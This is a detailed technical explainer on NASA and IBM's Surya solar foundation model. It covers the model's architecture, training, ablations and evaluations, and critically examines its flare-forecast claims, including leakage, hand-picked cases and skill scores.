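The optional term b depends on how far apart two patches are. Surya's developers say its windows don't overlap, whereas Zhu and colleagues gave each window a margin that overlaps the neighbouring windows.

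Long-range attention covers the whole image in compressed form. The network first reduces the 65,536 keys and values to a much smaller number, r, of summaries. Each summary is a weighted average over all the tokens:

K̄ = αK and V̄ = αV

Every token then compares its query with the r summary keys:

softmax(QK̄ᵀ / √d) V̄

The network calculates the averaging weights α from the keys, so the summaries change with the image. Earlier methods learned one fixed set of weights for each position, which would suit the Sun poorly because active regions appear in different places and move across the disk. With weights that depend on the image, a summary could in principle collect the bright patches wherever they are.

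For example, if each window held 8 by 8 tokens and there were 64 summaries (numbers chosen for illustration, not Surya's own settings), each token would need 128 scores instead of 65,536. The whole image would need 8.4 million scores instead of 4.3 billion, or 512 times fewer.

Zhu and colleagues combined the two kinds of attention by putting the nearby keys and the summaries into one softmax, so that each token can divide its attention between them. But averaging many keys makes the numbers in a summary smaller than those in an ordinary key. The summaries therefore get low scores at the start of training, and the network is slow to learn to use distant information. Zhu and colleagues corrected this by rescaling both groups to the same size before computing the scores. In their experiments on text, the models with this correction had consistently lower error. Surya's developers also rescale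 the two branches before joining them.

This design loses some detail from distant regions. A token receives full information from its own window, but from the rest of the disk it receives only averages and whatever the spectral blocks have already passed on. This is probably a good tradeoff for predicting an image one hour ahead, since most of what happens to a patch in that time depends on its surroundings.

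"Long" and "short" refer to distance across the image, not time. NASA writes that combining spectral and attention layers lets Surya detect "broad, long-term solar patterns" as well as fleeting changes. But the network receives only two snapshots an hour apart, so it can't follow an active region's growth over several days and can only infer the region's stage from its current appearance.

### The decoder

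The decoder is a single linear layer that reverses the first step. It expands the 1,280 numbers of each token into a patch of 16 by 16 pixels in 13 channels, or 3,328 numbers, and the patches together form the predicted images. Because each patch comes from only 1,280 numbers, the decoder can't produce every possible pattern of pixels, which limits fine detail.

The sizes of the layers show where Surya's parameters are:

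| Part of the network | Parameters (millions) | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| First layer (6,656 × 1,280 weights) | 8.5 | 2% |
| Frequency weights in the two spectral blocks | 169.1 | 46% |
| Attention, feed-forward networks and the rest | 184.3 | 50% |
| Decoder (1,280 × 3,328 weights) | 4.3 | 1% |
| Total | 366.2 | |

### Why the developers trained it to forecast

Surya's pretraining had one goal, which was to predict the images one hour ahead. This needs no labels, since the archive already contains the right answer. The developers scored each prediction by its mean squared error (MSE). If Xₜ is the latest observation, Xₜ₋₁ the one an hour earlier and f the network:

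L = (1/N) ‖Xₜ₊₁ − f(Xₜ, Xₜ₋₁)‖²

To calculate the mean squared error (MSE), the developers subtracted the predicted value from the real one at every pixel in every channel, squared the differences and averaged them. They did this after the logarithm and rescaling described earlier, so the differences are in standard deviations of each channel. An MSE of 0.22 corresponds to a typical error of about 0.47 standard deviations.

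The score weights every pixel equally, and about half of the pixels in each image lie outside the Sun's disk. A flare that brightens an area of 100 by 100 pixels covers only 0.06% of the image. Squaring the errors partly offsets this, because one pixel wrong by ten standard deviations counts as much as a hundred wrong by one. Flares therefore affect the training, but the network could score well mostly by predicting the ordinary Sun accurately.

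Minimizing MSE also tends to blur fine detail, because when several futures are possible, the prediction with the lowest expected error is their average. For example, if an active region has a 10% chance of flaring within the hour, the best prediction by this measure is a slightly brighter patch rather than a flare.

The usual alternative to training a network on forecasting is to train it to fill in hidden parts of an image. NASA and IBM did this for the first Prithvi model, but the engineers' early attempt to do the same for the Sun failed. The developers also chose forecasting because many of Surya's intended tasks are forecasts. They point to AI weather models, which have learned complex changes in the atmosphere from data alone by predicting the next time step. According to IBM Research, the team hoped forecasting would force the network to learn the Sun's geometry, magnetic structure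 and uneven rotation, which it needs to predict well.

This choice makes the model harder to use for tasks that need one answer for the whole Sun, such as whether a strong flare will occur in the next 24 hours. The decoder turns each final token into the future image of that token's own patch, so the token has to contain mostly local information, and these tasks need an added step to combine the tokens. In a network that fills in hidden patches, the visible tokens must together contain enough information to rebuild the rest of the image, which encourages each of them to hold some information about its surroundings. The developers say readers should take this contrast "with a grain of salt", because the tokens of such networks also contain the data at their own location.

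Other teams have tried both masking and a third approach, contrastive training, on SDO images. The team behind SDO-FM trained one version of its model to fill in masked images, and *CORONA-Fields* used the representations from that training, together with a spacecraft's position, to classify the solar wind. Its accuracy was modest, but the result suggests that a network trained by masking learns something about the solar wind. Contrastive training teaches a network to give similar representations to inputs that belong together, such as an ultraviolet image and a magnetic map from the same moment. *Contrastive Heliophysical Image Pretraining for Solar Dynamics Observatory Records* (2025) argues that most solar models ignore the connection between AIA and HMI data, and that a training goal could make them learn it.

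That criticism partly applies to Surya. Its first layer mixes the data from both instruments, so the network can use magnetic maps to predict ultraviolet images, but the training goal doesn't require it to. If the last 171 Å image is already a good guide to the next one, the network can predict well while making little use of the magnetic data. Surya's developers suggest that future models could address this by training the network to translate one channel into another as well as to forecast.

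Little direct evidence shows which training goal works best. The developers compared designs, but never changed the training goal while keeping the network the same. Measuring how much pretraining helps with a later task also requires training an identical network on that task from random starting values. *Cross-Modal Solar Image Synthesis* (2026) adapted Surya to produce ultraviolet images from observations in an infrared helium line. Its authors say they did not run this comparison, so the accuracy of their results can't be attributed to pretraining.

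### The two phases of training

In the first phase, the developers trained Surya only on one-hour forecasts, running 160,000 steps on 128 A100 GPUs. Each step adjusted the model's parameters using the average over 128 examples, one per GPU, for a total of about 20.5 million examples. The 2,882 training days contain at most 346,000 different starting times at 12-minute intervals, so if the developers used all of them, the model went through the whole set about 60 times. That is enough repetition that it could memorise striking events, so accurately predicting a flare from the training days is weak evidence that it can forecast new ones.

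The learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment, fell gradually from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻⁵ along a cosine curve. Surya didn't need the short warm-up at a lower rate that many training runs start with to keep the network stable. The developers also capped the size of the gradients, which are used to calculate each adjustment, at 0.1 to keep a single unusual example from disrupting the training.

Three techniques made the model fit into memory:

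- The developers divided the parameters among the GPUs, so that no GPU had to store all of them permanently.
- The attention blocks calculated with 16-bit numbers, which take up half the space. The first and last layers and the Fourier transforms kept 32 bits.
- Where memory was tight, the GPUs discarded intermediate results and recalculated them when they needed them again. This saves memory but takes more time.

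The second phase dealt with forecasts further ahead. Surya always predicts one hour, so to look two hours ahead it has to use its own prediction as an input. This is called a rollout:

X̂ₜ₊₁ = f(Xₜ, Xₜ₋₁)

X̂ₜ₊₂ = f(X̂ₜ₊₁, Xₜ)

The hat marks a predicted image. In the first phase the network had received only real images, so it had no practice with inputs that contained its own mistakes. Those mistakes can grow with every hour. In rollout tuning, the developers therefore had the network make several predictions in a row and scored them all. For two steps, the loss is:

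L = (1/2N) (‖Xₜ₊₁ − X̂ₜ₊₁‖² + ‖Xₜ₊₂ − X̂ₜ₊₂‖²)

The first term is the same error as before. The second is the error of the two-hour forecast, which also depends on the one-hour forecast. Training on the sum pushes the model toward one-hour forecasts that are accurate and also work well as input for the two-hour forecast.

| Phase | Hours ahead | Steps | Learning rate | GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
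| One-hour forecasts | 1 | 160,000 | 10⁻⁴ falling to 10⁻⁵ | 128 |
| Rollout tuning | 2 | 20,000 | 10⁻⁵ | generally 64 |
| Rollout tuning | 3 | 4,000 | 10⁻⁶ | generally 64 |
| Rollout tuning | 4 | 4,000 | 10⁻⁶ | generally 64 |
| Rollout tuning | 5 | 4,000 | 10⁻⁶ | generally 64 |

The two-hour stage was much longer than the others partly because the model was still improving at its 20,000th step, and partly because each step takes more time when the rollout is longer. NASA and IBM released the version tuned to five hours. The tuning improved longer forecasts but made the one-hour forecast very slightly worse.

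The developers stopped at forecasts five hours ahead because they couldn't load images fast enough to keep the GPUs busy. A one-hour example consists of two input stacks and one target stack, which take up 2.6 gigabytes at 32 bits, so the first phase alone required loading about 54 petabytes onto the GPUs. A five-hour example needs seven stacks. The developers estimate that an 80-gigabyte A100 has enough memory to tune Surya for forecasts up to 24 hours ahead without changing the code.

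### Testing parts of the design

To find out which parts of the network matter, the developers ran an ablation study, in which they removed or replaced one part at a time and trained each version the same way, for 10,000 steps on 16 GPUs. The losses below are for one-hour forecasts, and memory is in mebibytes (MiB), each slightly more than a megabyte.

| Version | Parameters (millions) | GPU memory (MiB) | MSE |
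|---|---|---|---|
| Surya's design | 366.19 | 56,247 | 0.2198 |
| Attention in place of spectral gating | 210.39 | 59,823 | 0.2196 |
| One input image | 361.93 | 55,411 | 0.2286 |
| Perceiver as tokeniser | 351.52 | 52,721 | 0.2346 |

All four did far better than persistence (0.594) and than a tiny model that only learns the Sun's rotation (0.338).

When the developers replaced Surya's spectral blocks with two more attention blocks, the model shrank from 366 million parameters to 210 million, but its loss stayed practically the same. The full parameter count therefore overstates the model's capacity. The spectral blocks do reduce memory use, by 6% according to the technical paper and 5% according to IBM Research, which adds that they may have helped to filter out noise.

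The test was short, however. At one example per GPU, each run used 160,000 examples, less than 1% of the number in the first phase of pretraining and too few to include every training image once. Large weight matrices may need more data to become useful, or they may begin to memorise, and the experiment can't show which happened in the full run.

Using two input images instead of one reduced the loss by 3.8%. The developers expected a benefit because two images show motion, but they found the single-image version surprisingly good. They suggest this is partly because the first layer compresses a single image less, reducing 3,328 numbers to 1,280. It therefore loses less detail, which may offset some of the missing information about motion. Another likely reason is that the Sun's rotation hardly varies. Once the network has learned the rotation, it can predict from one image where most features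 will be in an hour. The second image helps mainly with features that are growing, fading or moving in some other way.

Surya's first layer, a simple linear layer, compresses the input heavily. The developers tried replacing it with a perceiver, a more elaborate tokeniser that uses attention to combine the channels. Solaris, the earlier solar forecasting model, and some weather models use one. In Surya, the loss rose by almost 7%. But the perceiver needed so much memory that the developers had to enlarge the patches to 32 by 32 pixels, so each token had to represent four times as many numbers. The perceiver was therefore a poor choice within Surya's memory limits, but the test doesn't show that a linear layer is better when both use patches of the same size.

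The developers also tried handling the Sun's rotation separately. They first trained the tiny rotation model and then had the transformer predict only the difference between that model's output and the real image. This worked less well than predicting the whole image directly, although weather models often use a similar shortcut, predicting the change from the present state. Johannes Schmude, who led the work at IBM, was probably referring to this experiment when he told IBM Research that Surya did better when left to learn the rotation from the data.

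## Tests of predicted solar images and of single flares

Roy and colleagues tested Surya's image forecasts by measuring the average error on held-out images, up to 12 hours ahead, and by comparing predicted with real images for three solar flares. The average error shows that Surya predicts the Sun well under ordinary conditions, but it hardly measures how well Surya predicts flares. The predictions for the three flares look impressive, but three flares are too few to judge by, and the developers chose them knowing what had happened.

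### Average error

An MSE of 0.2 is hard to interpret without a trivial forecast's score, so the developers compared Surya with two simple forecasts. The first, persistence, reuses the latest image unchanged and had an MSE of 0.594 one hour ahead. It scores poorly because the Sun's rotation moves features across the image, and a sharp feature that has moved counts as an error twice, at its old position and at its new one.

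The second is a tiny network of 642 parameters that learns the Sun's rotation. It takes a pixel's coordinates and returns an arrow, and a program then shifts the latest image along these arrows. The arrows are the same for every image, so the network can't respond to anything happening on the Sun. Its MSE was 0.338, so accounting for rotation alone removes 43% of the error of persistence.

Surya's error was 0.220 in the short training run that the developers used to compare designs. Full training, with 128 times as many examples, lowered it to 0.201, a reduction of only about 8%. The comparison is approximate because the simple forecasts scored about 1% worse in the later evaluation. The table below gives the errors from that evaluation.

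| Hours ahead | Persistence | Rotation model | Surya before rollout tuning | Surya as released |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.599 | 0.342 | 0.201 | 0.202 |
| 2 | 0.706 | 0.401 | 0.227 | 0.224 |
| 6 | 0.944 | 0.597 | 0.294 | 0.270 |
| 12 | 1.168 | 0.800 | 0.385 | 0.317 |

The released Surya model's error in predicting the Sun is 41% lower than the rotation model's at one hour ahead and 60% lower at 12 hours. Surya's error at 12 hours is also lower than the rotation model's at one hour.

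Rollout tuning, which trains the network on its own predictions, helped most at long range. Tuning to two, three, four and five hours reduced the 12-hour error by 10.9%, 12.3%, 14.9% and 17.8% relative to the untuned model. The gains were still growing when the developers stopped. At two hours, the range featured in the publicity, the released model is only 1.7% better than the untuned one.

Roy and colleagues suggest that these results show a model that is "to some extent, physics-aware" and not just memorising. Some of Surya's advantage, though, probably comes simply from its smooth output, which adds very little noise of its own. Every real image contains unpredictable noise, so a forecast that copies the last image adds that image's noise to the noise in the image it is compared with. The developers point out that averaging the two latest images would improve persistence, but they kept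 the plain version because they only wanted a reference point. They report no smoothed version of the rotation model, which would have been harder to beat.

Surya's error also grows slowly, from 0.202 at one hour to 0.224 at two. If most of the one-hour error came from changes on the Sun that the model failed to predict, the second hour should add much more error. So much of the one-hour error is probably noise and fine detail that changes within the hour.

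### Blurring and noise reduction

Training on mean squared error rewards smooth images even where the real Sun has sharp features. Suppose a thin bright loop, one unit brighter than its surroundings, is equally likely to be in either of two neighbouring pixels an hour from now. A sharp forecast puts the whole unit in one pixel. Half the time it has no error, and half the time it is wrong by one unit in both pixels, for a total squared error of 2, so its expected squared error is 1. A blurred forecast puts half a unit in each pixel and is always wrong by half a unit in both, for a total squared error of 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5. Blurring halves the expected squared error, so the network learns to blur features whose position it can't predict exactly.

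Roy and colleagues compared 600-by-600-pixel close-ups of Surya's one-hour-ahead predictions with the real images. Surya lost the finest details of the magnetic map and blurred some of the loops at 171 Å. These errors matter for studying small structures in predicted images and may also matter for forecasting flares, because the thin boundaries between opposite magnetic polarities are among the best warning signs.

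The same averaging reduces noise in the faint channels at 94 and 335 Å, where the telescope collects few photons and neighbouring pixels differ by chance. The best guess for a randomly fluctuating pixel is its average value, so Surya's predictions at these wavelengths look cleaner than the observations. Roy and colleagues think this could help scientists study small features in the hottest gas. They don't measure the effect, though, and a network that removes unpredictable fluctuations would also remove real brightenings that are small and brief.

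The developers tried to sharpen the images with a probabilistic version of Surya. A deterministic model always gives the same output for the same input. In the probabilistic version they injected random noise into the attention blocks, so that each run gives a different possible future. They trained it on the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which for a real value y can be written as:

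CRPS = E|X − y| − ½ E|X − X′|

X and X′ are two independent predictions, and E means the average over many runs. The first term is small when predictions are close to the truth. The second rewards predictions for differing from each other, so always predicting the same blurred average has no advantage. If a region had a 10% chance of flaring, an ideal version would show a full flare in one run out of ten, and forecasters could get the probability by counting the runs with a flare.

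This version produced more detail, especially in the magnetic maps, but occasionally introduced faults the size of a single token (16 by 16 pixels). NASA and IBM released the deterministic model. Roy and colleagues suggest diffusion models, which many image generators use, as another possible solution.

### Why the average says little about flares

A flare fills so few pixels that missing it completely would hardly change Surya's average error. Suppose Surya left out a flare of 100 by 100 pixels and was wrong by five standard deviations in those pixels at 94 and 131 Å, the two wavelengths where flares are clearest. The MSE of that image would rise by about 0.002, or 1% of Surya's usual error of 0.202. If one image in 20 contained such a flare, the average over all images would rise by about 0.0001.

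An error measured only on flaring regions would be more informative, but the developers don't report one. Their evidence on flares consists of individual cases.

### Three flares and their official times

The developers ran Surya on images taken shortly before three flares and examined the images it predicted. Comparing the times of the input images with each flare's official start in the GOES X-ray record shows whether the prediction came before the flare began. All times below are in Universal Time.

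| | 15 March 2015 | 7 January 2014 | 13 January 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class as announced at the time | C9.1 | X1.2 | M5.6 |
| Official start | 01:15 | 18:04 | 04:13 |
| Official peak | 02:13 | 18:32 | 04:24 |
| Predicted image near the peak | 02:12 | 18:24 | 04:24 |
| Latest input, if that image is a two-hour forecast | 00:12 | 16:24 | 02:24 |
| Time from latest input to official start | 63 minutes | 100 minutes | 109 minutes |
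| Surya's training data | included | left out (buffer day) | left out (buffer day) |

The March times come from a NOAA bulletin in CCMC's *CME Scoreboard* (2015), a public record of storm forecasts. The January 2014 times come from Poollicht.be's *Sunspot region AR11944*, and the January 2015 times come from The Watchers (2015). Bloomfield (2014) and Milligan (2015) gave the original classes of the two January flares in messages to a network of flare observers.

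Some archives now list higher classes for the same flares. NOAA's forecasters used to apply a scaling factor to the X-ray measurements, according to SpaceWeatherLive's *Viewing archive of Wednesday, 8 January 2014* (2014). Without it, the values are about 1.4 times higher. The X1.2 flare becomes an X1.8 and the M5.6 an M8.1. By the same factor, the C9.1 flare of March 2015 would be about an M1.3, so whether it counts as a strong flare depends on the scale used.

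The flare of 15 March 2015 is the only case for which NASA gives all four image times. The inputs are from 23:12 and 00:12, and the outputs are for 01:12 and 02:12. A patch of the Sun brightens clearly between the two predicted images, as it did in reality. The last input was taken about an hour before the flare, which was a C9.1. It also came before a small C2 flare at 00:41 and a filament eruption that began at 00:45.

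But Surya had trained on this day, possibly dozens of times. Roy and colleagues would expect a model trained on MSE to at least memorize such an event, because a flare's bright pixels produce large errors. They present the case as a first check and use the January flares as a real test.

The brightening is the flare, although NASA describes it as a CME. The flare peaked one minute after the time of the second predicted image. A CME also erupted that night, and it caused a severe geomagnetic storm two days later. Knowing about an eruption is not enough to forecast a storm like this. NOAA's forecasters had already seen this CME in images from coronagraphs, which block out the Sun's disk to show the gas around it. According to NOAA's *St. Patrick's Day 2015 Geomagnetic Storm*, they expected at most a minor storm on 18 March, and the CME arrived about 15 hours earlier than they had forecast.

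NASA illustrated its announcement with the flare of 7 January 2014, the strongest of the three. The caption gives an input from 3:24 pm and a forecast for "three hours later", 6:24 pm. Since Surya takes two inputs an hour apart, the 3:24 pm input is most likely the first. The second would then be from 4:24 pm, which would make this an ordinary two-hour forecast and not evidence of a three-hour lead. Roy and colleagues also show a run that started slightly later, in which the flare appears in the first predicted image, one hour ahead.

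The flare on 13 January 2015 rose from start to peak in only 11 minutes. A second, weaker M-class flare followed from the same region about half an hour later. The region was close to the Sun's western edge, where foreshortening made it appear roughly a third of its true width, so any warning sign Surya found there came from this narrowed view. Milligan noted that the region was too close to the edge for its magnetic structure to be confirmed.

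### Did the inputs show the flares beginning?

NASA writes in its caption for the 7 January images that Surya works from a flare's "beginning phase", but this doesn't fit the official times. 15:24 was 160 minutes before the flare began, and 16:24 was 100 minutes before.

Any predicted image showing one of these flares on its way to the peak must also use inputs from before the flare's official start, because Surya's shortest forecast is one hour and all three flares took less than an hour to peak. Only forecasts of a flare's later decline can use inputs that show the flare.

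NASA doesn't explain "beginning phase", which could refer to slow changes in the region before the X-rays began to rise. The official start time depends on the X-ray brightness of the whole Sun, so a small part of a region can brighten earlier without changing that time. By the official times, the January images are forecasts from before the flare, which makes the result more surprising than NASA's wording suggests.

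### The brightness curves of 13 January 2015

To check whether bright patches in the predicted images were too faint or appeared at the wrong time, Roy and colleagues added up the pixel values in each channel and plotted the totals against time for both the predicted and the real images. They report that the curves match closely, especially near the rapid changes around 04:24, in every channel except 1600 Å.

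The predicted curve joins the results of many short forecasts. The developers ran Surya repeatedly, each time from two real images an hour apart, and each run produced one prediction for an hour ahead and one for two hours ahead, so some times have more than one predicted value. Surya therefore kept receiving new observations. For example, the one-hour forecast for 05:24 uses an input taken at the flare's peak, and following the decline from there is a much easier task.

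The flare's rise is the hard part to predict. Surya's archive has one set of images every 12 minutes, and this flare started and peaked between the images for 04:12 and 04:24. To predict the rise one hour ahead, Surya had to predict no flare from images taken at 02:12 and 03:12, and a flare at its peak from images taken at 02:24 and 03:24. Neither pair shows the flare, so Surya would have to infer the time of the eruption to within 12 minutes from the differences between them.

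It would also have to make the network almost certain. A network trained on MSE predicts an average of the possible outcomes, and because Surya works with logarithms, this average is much closer to the faint outcome than one might expect. For a pixel that has a brightness of 100 without a flare and 10,000 with one, Surya's scale gives the following best predictions:

| Chance of a flare | Best prediction for the pixel |
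|---|---|
| 10% | 196 |
| 50% | 1,321 |
| 90% | 6,723 |
| 100% | 10,000 |

Even with a 50% chance of a flare, the network should predict only 13% of the flare's brightness. If Surya's curve does reach the height of the observed one at 04:24, the network predicted the flare and its timing as if both were certain.

Predicting the hour of a flare from two snapshots would be a major discovery, so the result should first be checked for ordinary explanations. For instance, a mismatch between the times of the input and target images could produce the same curves. Roy and colleagues don't describe such a check, and they don't identify what in the inputs indicated the flare.

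Surya's project scientist, Muñoz-Jaramillo, seems cautious about the image forecasts. In his slides, he labels the pretraining task, predicting the next image, "Highly experimental!". Five later slides, directly after a list of tests that ends with image forecasting, are headed "A tantalizing, but brittle result", and the last repeats the "experimental" label. He doesn't name the result in the headings, but the image forecasts are the most likely candidate.

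### Could Surya have seen these regions before?

Roy and colleagues write that the two January dates are far enough from the training data for leakage not to be a concern. The dates alone don't prove this, because an active region can stay in view for about two weeks. The last training day before each flare was 31 December, seven days before one flare and 13 before the other.

The histories of the two regions support the developers' conclusion better than the dates do. According to SpaceWeatherLive's *Sunspot region AR12257*, observers first listed the region behind the 2015 flare on 7 January, when it was small and near the middle of the disk. It had probably just formed there, and that part of the Sun was on the far side on 31 December. The region rotated out of view in mid-January. If it survived long enough to return, it would have left the disk again by about 11 February, before training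 days resumed on 15 February.

The region that flared on 7 January 2014 first appeared at the Sun's eastern edge on 2 January, two days after the last training day. It was already very large on 3 January, so it had grown on the far side of the Sun and may have existed during the previous rotation. If so, Surya's training data would include images of it from the first half of December 2013. This overlap would be weak, because the network could not have learned the hour of the flare from images taken a month earlier.

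So these two results probably don't come from memorising the same regions at nearly the same time, as the March result might.

### Flares chosen after the event

A more serious problem is that the developers chose the cases knowing when each flare had happened, and started Surya just before it. They show only hits, and don't report how many flares Surya missed or how often it predicted a flare that never came. Without those numbers, nobody can calculate a True Skill Statistic or any other score for the image forecasts.

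Less is known about false alarms. A model that brightened every large, complex region would also have produced a hit on 7 January 2014, when flares were already expected. The same region had produced an M7.2 flare that morning. At 12:40, more than five hours before the X-class flare, Belgium's space weather centre, the SIDC, put the chance of M-class flares at 50% or more, according to the bulletin in SpaceWeatherLive's *Viewing archive of Tuesday, 7 January 2014* (2014). Observers had also begun a "Major Flare Watch" on the region before it erupted, according to Bloomfield's message. Surya might add the hour of the flare to such forecasts, but testing that ability requires a count of false alarms. The curves for 13 January 2015 include quiet times before the flare and so provide some evidence against constant false alarms, but they cover only one region on one day.

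The number of cases is also very small. A model that catches only about a quarter of all flares would catch both of two randomly chosen flares about 6% of the time, so catching the two January flares would be compatible with such a model even if the developers had picked them at random. They didn't, so the result doesn't set even this loose lower limit on the share of flares Surya catches.

A proper test could use existing observations. The 153 test days contain up to 18,360 starting times at 12-minute intervals. One could run Surya from each, count an alarm whenever the predicted brightness at 94 or 131 Å jumps by a set amount, and compare the alarms with the GOES list of flares. The years after 2019, which the developers kept out of pretraining, would provide many more flares.

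### What "two hours ahead" means

The two hours in the paper is the time from the last input image to the second predicted one. It reflects how many steps the developers ran and is not a measured warning time. Surya can make images 12 hours ahead in the same way. In the three cases, a two-hour forecast would give 63 to 109 minutes' notice before the official start of the flare, and a one-hour forecast would give less.

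IBM Research used this setting to compare Surya with current practice, writing that scientists can currently tell an hour in advance whether a region is likely to flare, and that Surya "provided a two-hour lead" in experiments. It doesn't say how many experiments there were. The one-hour figure also describes current practice poorly, since official centres publish flare probabilities for the next day and beyond. Those forecasts are less specific than a picture of a flare at a given time, so their lead times aren't directly comparable with Surya's.

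Juan Bernabe-Moreno, the IBM director in charge of the collaboration, was more careful speaking to Engadget. He distinguished between forecasting whether a flare will occur in the next 24 hours and predicting what the Sun will look like in two hours. Many reports did not make that distinction. TechTarget credited Surya with picturing the site of a flare two hours before it begins, and the Space.com article *Meet Surya, the 1st-of-its-kind AI model NASA and IBM built to predict* said the model had predicted where a flare would happen up to two hours in advance. Roy and colleagues show such a prediction for two flares outside the training data.

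## The developers' test of 24-hour flare forecasts

Surya's developers, Roy and colleagues, published skill scores for only one kind of flare prediction, the yes-or-no forecast for the next 24 hours. They fine-tuned the model for this task and compared it with two older image-recognition networks, AlexNet and ResNet50. Surya showed real but modest skill, with a True Skill Statistic (TSS) of 0.436, and beat both networks. AlexNet, the better of the two, scored 0.358. It's unclear how much of Surya's skill comes from its pretraining, because the comparison networks were weak and the developers don't state which days they tested on.

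### The task and its labels

The network receives two sets of images, taken an hour apart, and predicts whether at least one M- or X-class flare will start anywhere on the visible Sun in the next 24 hours. According to the SuryaBench paper, Roy and colleagues prepared the correct answers from the list of flares detected by NOAA's GOES satellites. They moved a 24-hour window along the list one hour at a time and labelled a window positive if its strongest flare was M1 or above. This produced 128,352 labels from May 2010 to December 2024, one for almost every hour of the period.

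A flare counts only if it starts within the forecast window, so one already under way at the time of the last image doesn't count. Every correct "yes" therefore came before a strong flare began, though perhaps only minutes before. But active regions often flare repeatedly, as the regions of January 2014 and January 2015 did, so a network could score many hits by predicting another flare whenever the images show one in progress.

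Consecutive 24-hour windows overlap by 23 hours, so a single isolated M-class flare makes 24 windows in a row positive. The 128,352 labels cover 5,348 days and contain much less independent information than the same number of non-overlapping windows would.

The dataset also has a second label, based on the sum of all flares of class C or above in the window. An M-class flare counts ten times as much as a C-class flare with the same number, and an X-class flare a hundred times as much. A day with flares of C2.2, M3.5, C7.7 and C5.3 scores 2.2 + 35 + 7.7 + 5.3 = 50.2. Any total above 10 is positive, so two C6 flares would be enough, although neither is strong. Surya's published scores use the first label, based on the strongest flare.

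The supplement to the SuryaBench paper gives the threshold for that label as 10⁻⁴ watts per square metre, where class X begins. This is probably a mistake, since the main text gives M1, which is 10⁻⁵, and the Surya paper also gives 10⁻⁵.

### Which days were in the test?

The Surya paper does not give the training or test period for the flare task. The team has published three ways of dividing the data. The SuryaBench paper divides the image archive by year. *Solar Flare Forecasting Labels*, an early version of the label dataset's page, divides each year by season. The later version, *Full-disk Solar Flare Forecasting Dataset* by Hong, Yang and Aydin, follows the pretraining dates and keeps the most recent years for the test.

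| Version | Training | Validation | Test | Does the test overlap Surya's pretraining? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SuryaBench paper | 2010–2018 | 2019 | 2020 | no |
| Early label page | January–June, 2010–2024 | July–September | October–December | yes, in nine of 15 years |
| Later label page | 15 February–31 December, 2010–2019 | 15–31 January, 2010–2019 | 2020–2024 | no |

If the published scores come from the seasonal division, Surya had an unfair advantage over AlexNet and ResNet50 on most of the test, because its pretraining covered the autumns of 2011 to 2019. The other two test periods fall entirely outside the pretraining years.

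Neither paper gives the share of test windows that contained a strong flare, but the published scores imply that it was about 11% (the calculation follows the table of scores). That is much too high for 2020, which was close to the solar minimum, and probably too low for 2020 to 2024, when the more active Cycle 25 rose to its peak. The scores may therefore come from the autumn months or from the January validation days, but the share isn't enough to tell which.

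Hong and colleagues put the windows from 1 to 14 January and 1 to 14 February, the buffer days of the pretraining split, in a separate file called "leaky_validation". The name marks them as too close to the training data for a fair test of flare forecasts. Both January flares in the image tests fell on buffer days.

### Fine-tuning with LoRA

Surya has 366 million parameters, far more than a few hundred days of strong flares can reliably adjust. The developers therefore froze the pretrained weights and trained only small corrections to them, a method called low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. For a layer with the frozen weight matrix W₀, the adapted matrix is:

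W = W₀ + (α / r) BA

A and B are two thin matrices that the network learns during fine-tuning, r is their rank, and α sets the strength of the correction. If W₀ has 1,280 rows and 1,280 columns, retraining it in full means adjusting 1,638,400 numbers. At a rank of 8, A has 8 × 1,280 numbers and B has 1,280 × 8. Together they have 20,480, or 1.25% as many. (The rank of 8 is an example, since the paper doesn't give the value used for flares.)

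The saving comes from passing the correction through only eight numbers. A calculates them from the layer's 1,280 inputs, and B turns them into a correction for all 1,280 outputs. The layer can therefore learn to react to at most eight new combinations of its inputs, and its pretrained behavior is otherwise unchanged. Roy and colleagues applied these corrections to selected layers, including those that calculate queries and keys for attention. They also penalized the squared size of A and B to discourage large changes.

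The developers got their strongest results with LoRA. They also point out that Surya beat the other networks with fewer trainable parameters. That count includes only the parameters that fine-tuning adjusts, but the whole pretrained network still has to run for every forecast.

### From 65,536 tokens to one answer

Roy and colleagues built five versions of pooling, the step that combines Surya's 65,536 local tokens into one answer for the whole Sun. The parameter counts below are for standard layers of Surya's width and show only the rough size of each method.

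| Method | How it combines the tokens | Approximate new parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Average pooling | averages all tokens | none |
| Max pooling | keeps the largest value at each of the 1,280 positions | none |
| Attention pooling | applies another attention layer, then adds up the tokens | 6.6 million |
| Transformer pooling | adds a full attention block with a token that collects the answer | 20 million |
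| Global class token | adds one extra token earlier in the network | 1,280 |

Average and max pooling also need one or more small layers to turn the 1,280 pooled numbers into a yes or no.

Averaging dilutes the signal from an active region. A region of 10 by 10 patches fills 100 tokens, which contribute only 0.15% of the average. Max pooling keeps extreme values and discards their surroundings. Roy and colleagues expect max pooling on a frozen network trained to predict images to return little more than the brightest spots. Both methods quickly reached reasonable flare scores and then stopped improving, and methods that take account of patterns overtook them.

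Attention and transformer pooling can learn which patches matter and how they relate to each other, but they "overfit heavily" on flares, meaning they fitted the training examples too closely and did badly on new ones. This happened because there was little flare data to learn from. The training period on the later label page contains about 3,100 days. If 11% of its windows are positive, they add up to about 330 days' worth of flaring, and many of those days share the same active regions. A pooling layer with millions of free parameters can memorise what those regions looked like without learning what made them flare.

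The global class token avoids most of this because it gathers information from the whole disk using layers that already exist. It is an extra token that belongs to no patch, and only its 1,280 starting values are new. The developers insert it after the two spectral layers, probably because the Fourier transform needs a complete grid with no extra token. It then passes through the eight attention blocks with the other tokens. Roy and colleagues don't say which of the five methods produced the published flare scores.

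### What the scores mean

| Model | TSS | HSS | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surya | 0.436 | 0.522 | 0.561 |
| AlexNet | 0.358 | 0.398 | 0.454 |
| ResNet50 | 0.018 | 0.028 | 0.055 |

A TSS of 0.436 means that the share of flaring periods Surya caught was 43.6 percentage points higher than the share of quiet periods it wrongly flagged. A model could get roughly the same score by catching 80% of flaring periods and wrongly flagging 36% of quiet ones, or by catching 46% and wrongly flagging 2%.

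The other two scores, the Heidke Skill Score (HSS) and F1, depend on how common flares are. Together, the three scores therefore determine the share of flaring periods, the share of those periods caught and the share of false alarms, apart from rounding. Surya's scores imply that flares followed about 11% of the test images. AlexNet's scores give the same share, and ResNet50's are consistent with it. The counts below, scaled to 10,000 forecasts, reproduce all nine published scores to three decimals.

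| Model | Hits | Misses | False alarms | Correct negatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surya | 488 | 582 | 181 | 8,749 |
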